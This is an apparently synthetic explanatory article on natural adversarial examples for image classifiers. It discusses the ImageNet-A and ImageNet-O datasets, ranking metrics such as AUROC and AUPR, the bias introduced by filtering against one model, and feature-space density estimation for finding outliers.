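# Finding natural adversarial examples with feature-space outlier detection and out-of-distribution detectors

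## Classifiers, features and rare inputs

A natural adversarial example is an unmodified, real-world input that people interpret easily but a machine-learning model gets wrong, such as a sharp photograph of a dragonfly that an image classifier mislabels. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected 7,500 such photographs, which took graduate students several months. The search is laborious because nobody knows which inputs in a large unlabelled collection a model gets wrong until a person has looked at them. One proposal is to look first at the inputs that least resemble the model's training data, on the guess that a model errs most where it had the fewest examples to learn from. Judging that proposal requires knowing what a classifier computes, how to measure resemblance, and how researchers score a ranking.

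### From pixels to a label

An image classifier takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Much of the research uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes. A typical ImageNet classifier takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value, so the input is 150,528 numbers. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the previous layer's output.

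The second-to-last layer usually outputs the *feature vector*. In ResNet-50, a widely used network, this is a list of 2,048 numbers. These numbers can serve as coordinates, making each image a point in *feature space*, where one can measure the distance between two images. Training tends to place images of the same class near each other because the final layer must separate the classes using only these numbers.

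That final layer turns the feature vector into one raw score per class, the *logit*. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The *softmax* function then converts the logits z into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Suppose a classifier with three classes gives a photograph the logits 5 for dog, 3 for wolf and 1 for sofa. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 87%, 12% and 2%, so the predicted label is dog. If the dog logit rises to 6, the probability of dog rises to about 95%.

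An ordinary softmax assigns probabilities that always add up to one over the listed classes, so it cannot give any probability to "none of these". The exponential also turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%. They concluded that the top probability alone is a poor measure of confidence. They also found that it tends to be lower for misclassified and out-of-distribution inputs than for correctly classified ones, so it is still useful for ranking inputs.

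### Rare inputs and ambiguous inputs

Two quantities run through the whole subject. The first, p(x), is how common an input x is. The second, p(y|x), is how the labels y are distributed given that input. Together they make up the joint distribution of inputs and labels:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

An input's probability p(x) and its label distribution p(y|x) do not determine each other. To a street camera, a pedestrian in a Halloween costume is rare, so p(x) is low, yet anyone can see that it is a pedestrian, and p(y|x) puts nearly all its weight on that label. A distant figure mostly hidden behind a parked van is common, so p(x) is much higher, but the picture may not show whether the figure is a person or a post, in which case p(y|x) spreads over several labels.

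*Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for self-driving cars at Waymo based on the distinction between "rare" and "hard" objects. Rare objects have little support in the training data, while hard objects are ambiguous, for instance because something blocks the view. More labelled examples should help a model with rare objects, such as people in costumes, but will not resolve the ambiguity when a van hides most of a figure.

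A classifier's softmax output is an estimate of p(y|x) learned from training examples. The estimate can be good where those examples are plentiful, but where they are few, training constrains it little, and the classifier can assign 95% probability to a wrong label. A search of the street pictures for evenly spread probabilities would then miss the costumed pedestrian. A search for low p(x) might find the picture, but only if the network gives the costume a feature vector far from those of ordinary pedestrians or traffic cones.

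An ordinary classifier doesn't directly estimate p(x), so anyone who wants an estimate has to build one separately, which may not always be worth the effort. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) takes the results with top softmax probabilities as evidence that models of p(y|x) can detect out-of-distribution inputs on their own.

Almost no photograph occurs twice, so we can't estimate p(x) for photographs by counting. We can instead estimate *density*, which is how much probability a distribution places around a point. Similarly, no two people stand on the same spot, but a population map can still show that there are more people around some spots than others. The relevant distribution here is the *training distribution*, the source from which the training inputs come, including how common each kind of input is. The training set is a finite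 sample from it. An *outlier* is an input that lies in a region of low density, or far from its nearest training examples.

Rarity is relative to the training data. If a fleet of cars records only during the day, night scenes will be outliers for its model, even though they are common on the road. Costumed pedestrians may be common in pictures taken on Halloween and still be outliers for a model trained on pictures from June.

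Density also depends on the space where it is measured. Shifting a photograph three pixels to the left changes thousands of pixel values but not its content, so raw pixel values are a poor guide to how similar two images are. Jiang and colleagues estimate density from feature vectors because, they explain, density models that work on raw inputs tend to pick up local correlations between pixels and miss the meaning of the picture.

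### Selecting from a pool

People's time for labelling is the scarce resource, and *pool-based selection* is the usual way to ration it:

1. Collect a large pool of unlabelled inputs.
2. Run the model on every input and compute a score, such as an estimate of how rare the input is.
3. Rank the pool by that score.
4. Have people label the items at the top, as many as the budget allows.
5. Use the labelled items as a test set, or add them to the training set and retrain the model.

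The procedure comes from active learning, the study of how to choose which examples to label so that training needs fewer labels. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) contrasts the procedure with stream-based sampling, in which the system decides whether to request a label for each input as it arrives, without comparing the whole pool. When the aim is retraining, researchers commonly repeat the procedure several times. *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks* (2020) describes a cycle of sampling, annotating and training that ends when the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

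In the Waymo system, for example, Jiang and colleagues first train a detector, a model that locates and names objects, on a smaller labelled collection. They then run it over the unlabelled recordings, extract a feature vector for every object it finds, and fit a density model to these vectors. An object's score is the negative logarithm of its estimated density, so the rarest objects rank first. Human labellers take objects from the top of the ranking and label each one's whole track, its path through the recording. An automatic labeller labels the remaining objects before retraining.

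A score that works well for choosing retraining data may work badly for choosing test data. Retraining needs the labels that improve the model most, and labels for heavily hidden objects help little because the objects remain ambiguous. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a small number of labels to estimate a model's average loss, which is its average penalty for bad predictions. Its ideal rule picks each input with a probability proportional to its expected loss. Ambiguity raises expected loss, so the figure behind the van belongs in the estimate, even though labelling it for retraining would waste money.

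They also point out that testing a model only on its least certain inputs will probably overestimate its average loss, since those inputs are harder than most. They propose choosing inputs at random with known, unequal probabilities and weighting the results accordingly. A test set meant only to expose errors doesn't need the weights, but without them its error rate is not the model's error rate in ordinary use. Such a test set also needs inputs with one clear right answer, which is a reason to prefer rare inputs to ambiguous ones.

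Researchers disagree about outliers even when the only goal is retraining. *A Survey of Active Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2022) reports that density-based strategies avoid outliers by preferring inputs that resemble many others in the pool, which is the opposite of the Waymo ranking. For tabular data, *An Expanded Benchmark that Rediscovers and Affirms the Edge of Uncertainty Sampling* (2023) supports the old practice of labelling whatever the model is least certain about.

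### Scoring a ranking

Researchers compare two scores by checking how well each puts the wanted items first in a collection that is already labeled. Suppose a score ranks ten images, four of them true outliers, from most to least suspicious: outlier, outlier, ordinary, outlier, ordinary, ordinary, ordinary, outlier, ordinary, ordinary. The outliers are the items to find, so they count as *positives*, and the ordinary images count as *negatives*.

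The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random positive ranks above a random negative. Four outliers and six ordinary images make 24 pairs. The first two outliers each rank above all six ordinary images, the third above five and the last above two, so 19 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 79%. A random ranking averages 50%.

The AUPR (area under the precision-recall curve) is based on *precision*, the share of true positives among the items flagged so far. A common way to compute the AUPR is to go down the list, note the precision at each positive, and average these values. Here the precisions are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/8, which average 81%.

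The false positive rate at 95% true positives is the share of negatives flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the positives. Lower is better. With only four outliers, catching 95% of them means catching all four. The threshold must therefore go down to the eighth image, which means also flagging four of the six ordinary images, or 67%.

Now let ten similar images stand in the place of each ordinary one, so that the same four outliers hide among 60 negatives.

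| Measure | 4 outliers among 10 images | 4 outliers among 64 images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC | 79% | 79% |
| False positive rate at 95% true positives | 67% | 67% |
| AUPR | 81% | 58% |
| AUPR of a random ranking, approximately | 40% | 6% |

Only the AUPR changes with the share of positives in the collection, because a random ranking has a precision of about that share at any depth. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) therefore gives the chance level as P / (P + N), for P positives and N negatives. An AUPR is meaningful only in comparison with its chance level. When Hendrycks and Gimpel used the top softmax probability to find their digit classifier's errors, the AUPR was 48%, against a chance level of 1.7%. When they counted the correct predictions as positives, it was 100%, against 98%. The 48% is much more impressive because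 it is further above chance. Hendrycks and colleagues report an AUPR of 16.2% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-O, a set of 2,000 photographs of things outside ImageNet's usual classes. Chance there is 16.67%, so the detector did no better than a random ranking.

Researchers often recommend the AUPR over the AUROC when positives are scarce, and Hendrycks and Gimpel gave that reason for reporting it. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that this general rule is wrong. They found the rule in 424 papers, 167 of which cited no source for it. They prove that the measures differ in which mistakes count most. In the ranking of ten, swapping the third and fourth images corrects one mistake, and so does swapping the seventh and eighth. Either swap adds 4.2 percentage points to the AUROC, but the first adds 6.3 points to the AUPR and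 the second adds 1.8.

McDermott and colleagues recommend the AUPR for tasks such as drug screening, where only the most promising candidates go on to costly experiments. Pool-based selection seems similar, since people label only the top-ranked inputs. But McDermott and colleagues also show that the AUPR can favour improvements in subgroups where positives are more frequent. In a search for rare inputs, a score could therefore get a high AUPR by repeatedly finding one common kind of unusual input.

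Finally, papers differ on which inputs they count as positive, which can mislead readers. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) counts ordinary inputs as positives, so its false positive rate is the share of foreign inputs that the detector accepts as ordinary. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (2021) counts foreign inputs as positives, as the example above does. The AUROC is the same either way, but the false positive rate for the ranking of ten is 50% instead of 67% when ordinary images are the positives.

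## What counts as a natural adversarial example

The definition of a natural adversarial example sets three conditions for an input:

1. Nobody has modified it.
2. People who look at it agree on the correct label.
3. The model predicts something else.

Under the third condition, whether a photograph is a natural adversarial example depends on the model. The same photograph can be a natural adversarial example for one classifier and easy for another. It can also stop being a natural adversarial example for a classifier when engineers retrain that classifier.

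Some authors add a fourth condition, that the model must be confident in its wrong answer. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (Lau, Subramani and colleagues, 2021) counts an error only if the model's confidence is above 80%. Hendrycks and colleagues set no minimum for the wrong class. In their set, the filtering models give the true class at most 15%, so a classifier that gives 14% to the true label, 16% to a wrong one and scatters the rest would meet this confidence condition.

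In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) ran a ResNeXt-50 classifier on three photographs from ImageNet-A. It classified a stingray as a volcano with 87.8% confidence, a lynx as a park bench with 72.8% and a garter snake as a stone wall with 32.2%. All three are errors, but only the stingray would count if the definition required 80% confidence. It seems better to keep confidence out of the definition and report it separately, because a search for uncertain predictions could find the snake but is very unlikely to find the stingray.

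### Hard cases

A photograph of people in white coats may be labelled "physician" even though nothing in it shows whether they are doctors or laboratory staff. A model that rejects the label has not clearly made a mistake. The second condition excludes this photograph, but applying it requires deciding how much agreement is enough. The example comes from *Is a picture of a bird a bird* (Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo, 2023), which counts a label as clear when at least 66% of raters give the same answer. Lau and colleagues take a majority vote among five. Under either rule, a sizeable minority may read a "clear" picture differently.

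A wrong label can make a correct prediction look like a model error. For example, if a website user labels a damselfly "dragonfly" and the classifier predicts "damselfly", the classifier is right but disagrees with the label. Wrong labels become more common when researchers select photographs for such disagreement. Suppose 1% of 100,000 photographs are mislabelled and the model gets 5% of the others wrong. The model then disagrees with the label on about 4,950 correctly labelled photographs and nearly all of the 1,000 mislabelled ones, so wrong labels make up about 17% of the selection. If the model got only 1% of the correctly labelled photographs wrong, wrong labels would make up about half. People therefore have to check the label as well as the picture.

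If a photograph of a dog on a sofa has "dog" as its one ImageNet label, a model that answers "sofa" is marked wrong even though the photograph shows a sofa. Hendrycks and colleagues kept only pictures showing a single class and left out classes that tend to appear together, such as "bee" and "honeycomb". Even so, one could say that the ResNeXt-50 that answered "stone wall" for the garter snake was naming the background, since it was responding to stone ground beside the snake. ImageNet-A avoids this particular dispute because its classifiers choose among 200 classes, and "stone wall" isn't one of them.

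An image of an unknown class needs a different test. A model with no moth label cannot label a moth correctly, so the error to test for is a high confidence score on any of the labels it does have. Researchers call a change in the set of classes *semantic shift*, and a change only in how the same classes look *covariate shift*. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O for semantic shift, using images of unknown classes, and ImageNet-A for covariate shift, using images of known ones.

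### Altered and generated images

A *perturbed adversarial example* starts from an ordinary picture x. An attacker searches for a picture x′ that the model gets wrong while no pixel value differs from the original by more than a small limit ε:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i

With ε = 8/255, an attacker can change each pixel value by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which people barely notice. To find a natural adversarial example, one searches existing pictures without changing their pixels. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a real attacker can often do this. To make a classifier fail, the attacker can pick a photograph it already misclassifies.

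Training on perturbed adversarial examples is the usual defence against them, but it does not help with natural ones. A ResNet-50 trained this way had 1.68% accuracy on ImageNet-A, compared with 2.17% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Detecting altered inputs is a separate problem with its own methods.

The definition also excludes images from generative models, because they are not photographs of real objects. A generated picture of a dragonfly is labeled with whatever someone asked the generator for, and a classifier may get it wrong because of a rendering flaw that no camera would produce. Earlier researchers generated synthetic images and kept the ones that fooled a target classifier. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their procedure as similar, except that they draw from real photographs.

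Even "unmodified" is an imprecise term. Fog, poor focus and leaves in front of the subject are allowed, since they were there when the photograph was taken. Cropping is harder to classify. Li and colleagues manually cropped the objects out of ImageNet-A pictures to make a second set, ImageNet-A-Plus. This left the pixels inside each crop unchanged but removed the background, which they suspected of causing many of the errors. A strict reader would exclude these crops. Classifiers still did far worse on them than people did.

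### How ImageNet-A came about

ImageNet-A uses 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues chose classes that would make mistakes glaring, because they thought confusing a Persian cat with a candle reveals more than confusing a Norwich terrier with a Norfolk terrier. They downloaded photographs from sites including iNaturalist and Flickr, where users supply the labels. They avoided search-engine rankings, which rely on neural networks and could therefore hide the pictures that such networks get wrong.

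Two ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet then filtered the pictures. One had further training on the 200 classes, while the other ignored its logits for the remaining 800. Each classified ten crops of every picture. A picture was removed if either network labelled any crop correctly or gave the true class more than 15% confidence. The shortlist could then contain each confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, at most 15 times. People made the final selection by hand.

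For dragonflies, the numbers shrank as follows:

| Stage | Photographs |
| --- | --- |
| Downloaded from iNaturalist | 81,413 |
| Left after the filter | 8,925 |
| On the shortlist | 1,452 |
| Chosen by hand | 80 |

The last step kept only as many pictures as the researchers wanted, and they say hundreds more would have qualified. Because of the limit of 15 pictures per wrong answer, a shortlist of 1,452 dragonfly pictures must contain at least 97 different wrong answers, so common mistakes make up a smaller share of it than of the model's errors overall. The 7,500 photographs in the finished set show a wide range of errors, but they can't be used to estimate how often each one happens.

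An ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 2.17% of these photographs correctly, while random guessing among 200 classes would give 0.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues put human accuracy at roughly 90%, which supports the claim that the pictures are clear, though people still miss about one in ten. The comparison by Li and colleagues instead lists ResNet-50 at 0.00%. Both ResNet-50 figures are plausible, because a network used to filter the photographs should score zero by construction, whereas the 2.17% comes from a ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues newly trained.

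The filter for ImageNet-A used only the classifiers' outputs and did not measure density in feature space, so an image from a dense region could be included as easily as one from a sparse region. This makes the dataset a fair test of whether natural adversarial examples are outliers.

Hendrycks and colleagues do report one number that seems to bear on that question, the Fréchet Inception Distance. To compute it, one passes two sets of images through a standard network called Inception, summarises each set's feature vectors by their mean μ and their covariance Σ (how the features vary together), and compares the summaries:

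FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The distance is zero when the two summaries are identical. It is 0.99 between ordinary ImageNet splits and about 50 between ImageNet-A and ImageNet, so ImageNet-A as a whole clearly differs from ImageNet. But the formula uses only averages and spreads, so it can't show where any single photograph lies. The distance would also be large if ImageNet-A consisted of familiar kinds of picture in unusual proportions.

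The pictures give some idea of why the classifiers fail. One network mistook a candle for a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, though the picture contained no pumpkin. Another picture, of a dragonfly near a yellow shovel, was classified as "banana". Li and colleagues examined 100 random pictures with a method that highlights the regions behind a prediction. In about 70% of the misclassified ones, the highlighted region did not overlap the object.

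They then tested the effect of the background directly by building object detectors, which locate an object before naming it, on top of existing classifiers. Accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 7.43% to 22.31% with ResNeXt-101 at the same image size, and from 38.09% to 45.74% with the stronger EfficientNet-B7. The background therefore explains part of the difficulty, but even the better detector got more than half of the images wrong.

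### Confident answers about unknown things

ImageNet-O reverses the rule for confidence. Hendrycks and colleagues started from ImageNet-21K, which has about 21,000 classes, and removed everything that belongs to the usual 1,000. From the rest they kept 2,000 pictures to which a ResNet-50 had assigned one of the 1,000 labels with high confidence. A good detector would give these pictures lower confidence than ordinary ones. The test mixes them with ImageNet's validation images for 200 classes, 50 per class. The unknown pictures are therefore 2,000 out of 12,000, which gives the chance level of 16.67%.

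The ResNet-50's AUPR is 16.2% because the score is the top softmax probability, and the researchers had filtered for pictures on which a ResNet-50's top probability was high. The result shows that confident mistakes about unknown objects exist and carry over to a fresh network, but not how common they are. It also doesn't show that detectors in general fail, because those that measure distances between feature vectors use information the filter didn't.

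Lau and colleagues applied the idea to object detectors, which draw a box around each object they name. Their source was Open Images, a collection of about 1.9 million annotated training pictures with boxes for 600 classes. Their filtering model, EfficientDet-D7, had learned the 80 categories of another collection, MSCOCO. They compared its boxes with the human ones by *intersection over union*, the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and looked for two kinds of error:

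- The predicted box overlaps a human box by more than 0.5, but the model names the wrong class with confidence above 0.8.
- No human box overlaps the predicted box by more than 0.5, yet the model's confidence is above 0.8.

This turned up 43,860 pictures. Five annotators then voted on whether each candidate's label was right, its box fitted, and its object was sharp, unobstructed and real rather than a drawing or a billboard. Only 7,934 pictures, or 18.1%, passed. The rest had looked like high-confidence errors, which gives a good idea of how much a search that trusts recorded labels would overcount.

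Researchers score object detectors by mean average precision, which summarises each category's precision-recall curve and averages over the categories. EfficientDet-D7 scored 53.4 on MSCOCO but only 13.6 on Natural Adversarial Objects. Part of the drop came from objects outside MSCOCO's 80 categories, such as a moth that the model labelled an umbrella and a shark that it labelled an airplane. When Lau and colleagues stopped counting those as errors, the score rose to 26.6, which is still about half the MSCOCO score, so the model also did worse on objects from known classes. The dataset therefore combines failures on known classes, which ImageNet-A tests, with failures on unknown classes, which ImageNet-O tests.

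Lau and colleagues also looked at feature space, which is unusual for papers on these datasets. They used a separate network to compute feature vectors of 2,048 numbers, then used UMAP to project them onto a two-dimensional map. Some regions of the map had few MSCOCO pictures but many from the new set. Three such clusters contained fish that the model misclassified as birds, insects misclassified as umbrellas, and vans misclassified as trucks.

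They conclude that the errors come from blind spots in MSCOCO. The evidence is suggestive, but they judged the densities by eye, and UMAP can distort densities when it reduces thousands of dimensions to two. MSCOCO also has no "fish" category, so a shortage of fish there is expected. Testing whether natural adversarial examples of *known* classes lie in sparse regions requires measuring density.

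### When people disagree

The other way to find natural adversarial examples is to ask people to guess where a model will fail. Google researchers ran a public challenge, CATS4ML, from January to April 2021. It covered 23 labels, ranging from "muffin" to "funeral", and participants searched Open Images for pictures whose machine-made labels they thought might be wrong. Parrish and colleagues report that only ten people submitted more than 14,000 picture-label pairs, of which 10,668 were valid and distinct.

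Professional raters then judged every pair, and those that looked like model errors or divided the raters went through a second round. Under the 66% rule, 4,300 pairs clearly matched their label and 2,264 clearly did not. The remaining 4,104, or 38.5%, were ambiguous, so many of the images participants found while looking for model errors were ones that people also disagreed on.

More than half of the 2,781 pairs for "bird" had no clear answer, so the ambiguity extended beyond labels like "Thanksgiving", where one might expect it. For one picture, 92% of American raters accepted the label "bird" while 86% of Indian raters said they were unsure. The wording of the question also affected the answers. In the first round raters said whether the label was in the picture, and in the second they said whether a machine had labelled it correctly. Of the 8,326 pairs that went through both rounds, 35.8%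 changed category. Most of these moved into or out of the ambiguous group, and very few switched between a clear yes and a clear no.

The second condition in the definition depends partly on who looks at the picture and what they are asked. This makes it hard to draw up a fixed list of natural adversarial examples. It is less of a problem for a test set, which can leave out doubtful pictures, though this takes more rating.

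Parrish and colleagues did so before testing six Google image classifiers. On the 6,564 clear pairs, the number of classifiers that disagreed with people was as follows:

| Classifiers in error | Pairs | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1,784 | 27.2% |
| One to five | 4,070 | 62.0% |
| All six | 710 | 10.8% |

Their text gives 18.4% as the share that fooled at least one classifier, but their own counts show that 18.4% fooled exactly one and 72.8% fooled at least one. People are evidently good at guessing where such models fail, although the six classifiers date from between 2015 and 2022, and older ones are easier to fool. For the 710 pairs that defeated all six, the reason raters gave most often was a similar shape (389 pairs), followed by an unusual depiction (234) and too much reliance on the background (212). Unusual depictions seem rare by definition, but objects with a similar shape,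 such as a muffin-shaped object that is not a muffin, may be quite common.

### Filtering against one model

ImageNet-A and Natural Adversarial Objects each selected pictures that particular models got wrong. They are therefore open to the objection that those models' low scores are weak evidence of how they compare with other models. A school would have the same problem if it compared pupils using an exam made up only of questions that one of them got wrong last year.

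Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied the effect in language tasks using an algorithm called AFLite. AFLite uses one model's internal representation of every example. In each round, it trains many weak classifiers on random portions of the training data and removes the test examples that most of them get right. The remaining examples are hard for that model. They repeated this with each of 18 models as the filter and scored all 18 on each resulting set.

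Filtering made the tests harder for nearly every model. On one task, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full test. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, and guessing gives 33%. But each model dropped several places in the ranking when the filter came from the same base model, except for the weakest models, which were already at the bottom. The order of the other models also changed from filter to filter, especially with strong filters.

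Stronger filters left behind examples on which the original annotators had agreed less, which is a more serious problem for the notion of a *natural* adversarial example. Phang and colleagues can't tell whether these examples are difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, but the arithmetic of wrong labels suggests that at least some are mislabelled.

ImageNet-A has a milder form of the problem. Its makers checked every picture by hand, which should remove most ambiguous ones, but the filter's effect is still visible in model scores. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models on many datasets in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. On ImageNetV2, a second test set that other researchers collected by ImageNet's method, a model's score is an almost perfectly linear function of its ordinary ImageNet accuracy. On ImageNet-A, the relationship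 bends sharply at ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy, about 76%. Scores stay near chance below that point and rise steeply above it.

That bend affects how two models compare on ImageNet-A. Two classifiers with accuracies of 65% and 72% on ordinary images will score about equally badly, while two at 78% and 82% will score very differently. The bend results from the choice of filter, and a stronger filter would presumably have moved it.

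The usual reply is that the errors transfer to models not used in the filtering. Hendrycks and colleagues report accuracies of 2.16% for DenseNet-121, about 90 percentage points lower than on ordinary photographs, and 2.11% for VGG-19. Both are close to the freshly trained ResNet-50's 2.17%, so sharing the filter's architecture seems to make almost no difference to accuracy. The errors also transfer in part to vision transformers, which, unlike these older networks, don't use convolutions. The transformer DeiT-small scored 19.1%, not far above the 14.59% of Res2Net-50, a convolutional network of similar size.

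Natural Adversarial Objects provides more mixed evidence. EfficientDet-D7, which was used as the filter, lost 74.5% of its score. The other six detectors lost between 36% and 72%, so the images are hard for all of them. EfficientDet-D7 was the best of the seven on MSCOCO but came third on the new set, where the smaller EfficientDet-D4 scored higher.

These images also fool other networks, so they do not just reflect one network's quirks. That does not make the sets fair for ranking models, and Phang and colleagues advise against judging a test's difficulty by the model that filtered it. Selecting images by their density in feature space would avoid this problem because it does not use model errors, but it would still not be neutral, since the feature space has to come from some model.

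### Scores since 2019

Models have since surpassed the early results on ImageNet-A. Much of the improvement came from different architectures and more training data, while the training methods that researchers had proposed for robustness helped little.

| System | ImageNet-A accuracy | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | 1.77% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| ResNet-50 | 2.17% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
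| ResNet-152 | 6.05% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| ResNet-50, first trained on ImageNet-21K | 11.41% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% | Hendrycks and colleagues |
| Detector with EfficientNet-B7 and extra adversarial training | 53.95% | Li and colleagues |

Training a model on labelled hard examples does not always fix its errors. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on 80% of ImageNet-A, about 6,000 pictures, and tested it on the rest. Accuracy stayed below 2%. Perhaps the errors are too varied for training on some to help much with others, and the limit on repeated confusions would add to that variety. Training first on ImageNet-21K, which has roughly 14 million pictures, did help.

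More recent work often starts from CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) lists 50.1% on ImageNet-A for CLIP ViT-B/16, without any training on ImageNet. This is a base-size model and its score is not the record for 2026, but it is more than twenty times the ResNet-50's score.

In the same comparison, further training on ImageNet in the ordinary way raises CLIP's accuracy on normal ImageNet pictures from 68.35% to 81.3% but lowers its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 50.1% to 36.6%. Gentler methods lose less accuracy on ImageNet-A. FLYP, for example, reaches 82.6% on normal pictures and 48.1% on ImageNet-A. Thousands of photographs in ImageNet-A are no longer adversarial for CLIP, but about a thousand of them become adversarial again after ordinary training on ImageNet.

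## Estimating density in feature space

Ranking a pool by rarity, or testing whether natural adversarial examples are outliers, requires a score for each feature vector that measures how sparse the training data are around it. Several methods produce such a score, and one can rate an input as very rare while another rates it as very common.

Suppose a network computes only one feature. The training examples of class A have the values 0, 0.5 and 1, those of class B have 9, 9.5 and 10, and a new input has the value 5. The new input clearly belongs to neither group, but the simplest density model, a single Gaussian (bell curve) fitted to all six training values, peaks at their mean, which is also 5. Its standard deviation is about 4.5. Under this model, the new input is more typical than any training example, with a density of 0.088 compared with 0.054 at 0.5, the middle of class A.

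### One Gaussian per class

The obvious fix is to give each class its own Gaussian. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) does this in four steps. Here, v is a feature vector, N is the number of training examples, and N_c is the number in class c.

1. Run the training images through the network and keep their feature vectors.
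2. Average them within each class: μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ_{i in c} v_i
3. Compute one covariance matrix for all classes: Σ = (1/N) Σ_c Σ_{i in c} (v_i − μ_c)(v_i − μ_c)ᵀ
4. Score a new input by its squared *Mahalanobis distance* to the nearest class mean: D²(v) = min_c (v − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ_c)

With one feature, D is the number of standard deviations between an input and a class mean. The class means in the example are 0.5 and 9.5, and the standard deviation within the classes is 0.41. The new input is 4.5 away from either mean, or about 11 standard deviations, while no training example is more than 1.2 standard deviations from its class mean. With more features, the inverse covariance rescales each direction by the data's spread in that direction. If one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and another of 0.1, a step of 1 counts as 0.1 along the first and 10 along the second.

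Ranking by D² is the same as ranking by the density of the nearest class's Gaussian, because the logarithm of that density is −D²/2 minus a constant that is the same for all classes.

The classes share one covariance matrix because, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains, there are usually too few examples per class to fit a separate matrix for each. For example, ImageNet has about 1,000 training images per class, and ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. The 1,000 feature vectors from one class have no spread in more than half of the 2,048 directions, so their covariance matrix has no inverse.

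Fitting takes one pass over the training set and one matrix inversion. After that, only the means and the matrix need to be stored.

The weak point is the assumption that each class is Gaussian, which Lee and colleagues support with a theoretical argument. If the classes were Gaussians with a shared covariance, Bayes' rule would give class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. The log density of every class contains the same term, −½vᵀΣ⁻¹v, which cancels when one compares classes. This leaves each class with a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is a logit. Lee and colleagues conclude that the features of a trained softmax classifier might also be Gaussian.

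But that reverses the implication. Multiplying all the class densities by any common function of v leaves the class probabilities unchanged, so many other distributions also lead to a softmax. The term that cancels also makes the density fall off far from the data, and training a classifier doesn't constrain it. Lee and colleagues also found that assigning images to the nearest class mean by this distance is about as accurate as the softmax classifier. This is good evidence that the distance picks the right class, but weaker evidence that it measures how rare an input is. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) tested the feature vectors of each class for normality and rejected it at the 5% level.

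### Kernel density estimation

A *kernel density estimate* assumes no overall shape. It places a small bump on every training point and averages the bumps. With n training points, d features and a Gaussian bump K,

p̂(v) = (1 / (n hᵈ)) Σ_i K((v − v_i) / h)

The *bandwidth* h is the width of each bump, and the density estimate depends heavily on it. One way to choose it is to leave out each training point in turn, estimate the density there from the others, and keep the bandwidth that makes the left-out points most probable. The last column below gives the geometric mean of those densities for the six training values.

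| Bandwidth | Density at 5 | Density at 0.5 | Left-out training points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | 0.67 | 0.000004 |
| 1 | 0.00005 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.053 | 0.048 | 0.041 |

With a bandwidth of 1, the estimated density at the new input is less than 1/3,000 of the density at the middle of class A. With a bandwidth of 5, the bumps of the two classes overlap so much in the gap that the new input gets a higher density than the middle of class A, as it did with the single Gaussian. With a bandwidth of 0.1, the new input gets almost no density, but so do ordinary values that fall between two training points. Testing each bandwidth on left-out training points selects 1.

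Only the bandwidth needs fitting, but every query requires computing its distance to all n training points. The method also works poorly with many features. In 2,048 dimensions, the squared distances to the two nearest training points might be 1,800 and 1,810. With h = 1, the bump on the second point then contributes e⁻⁵ times as much as the bump on the first, or less than 1%. The sum nearly equals its largest term, so the estimate ranks inputs almost exactly as the distance to the nearest neighbour does, and one can use that distance instead.

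### Distance to the k-th neighbour

Sun and colleagues do so, though usually with a neighbour further out than the first. They scale every feature vector to length one, sort the training vectors by their distance to the new one, and use the distance to the k-th:

r_k(v) = ‖v − v_(k)‖

A large distance means low density. The corresponding density estimate divides the share of training points within that distance by the volume of the ball that holds them,

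p̂(v) = k / (n · c_d · r_k(v)ᵈ)

where c_d is the volume of a ball of radius one in d dimensions. Both formulas rank inputs identically. The distance is easier to work with, because in 2,048 dimensions a distance 1% larger means a density about 700 million times lower.

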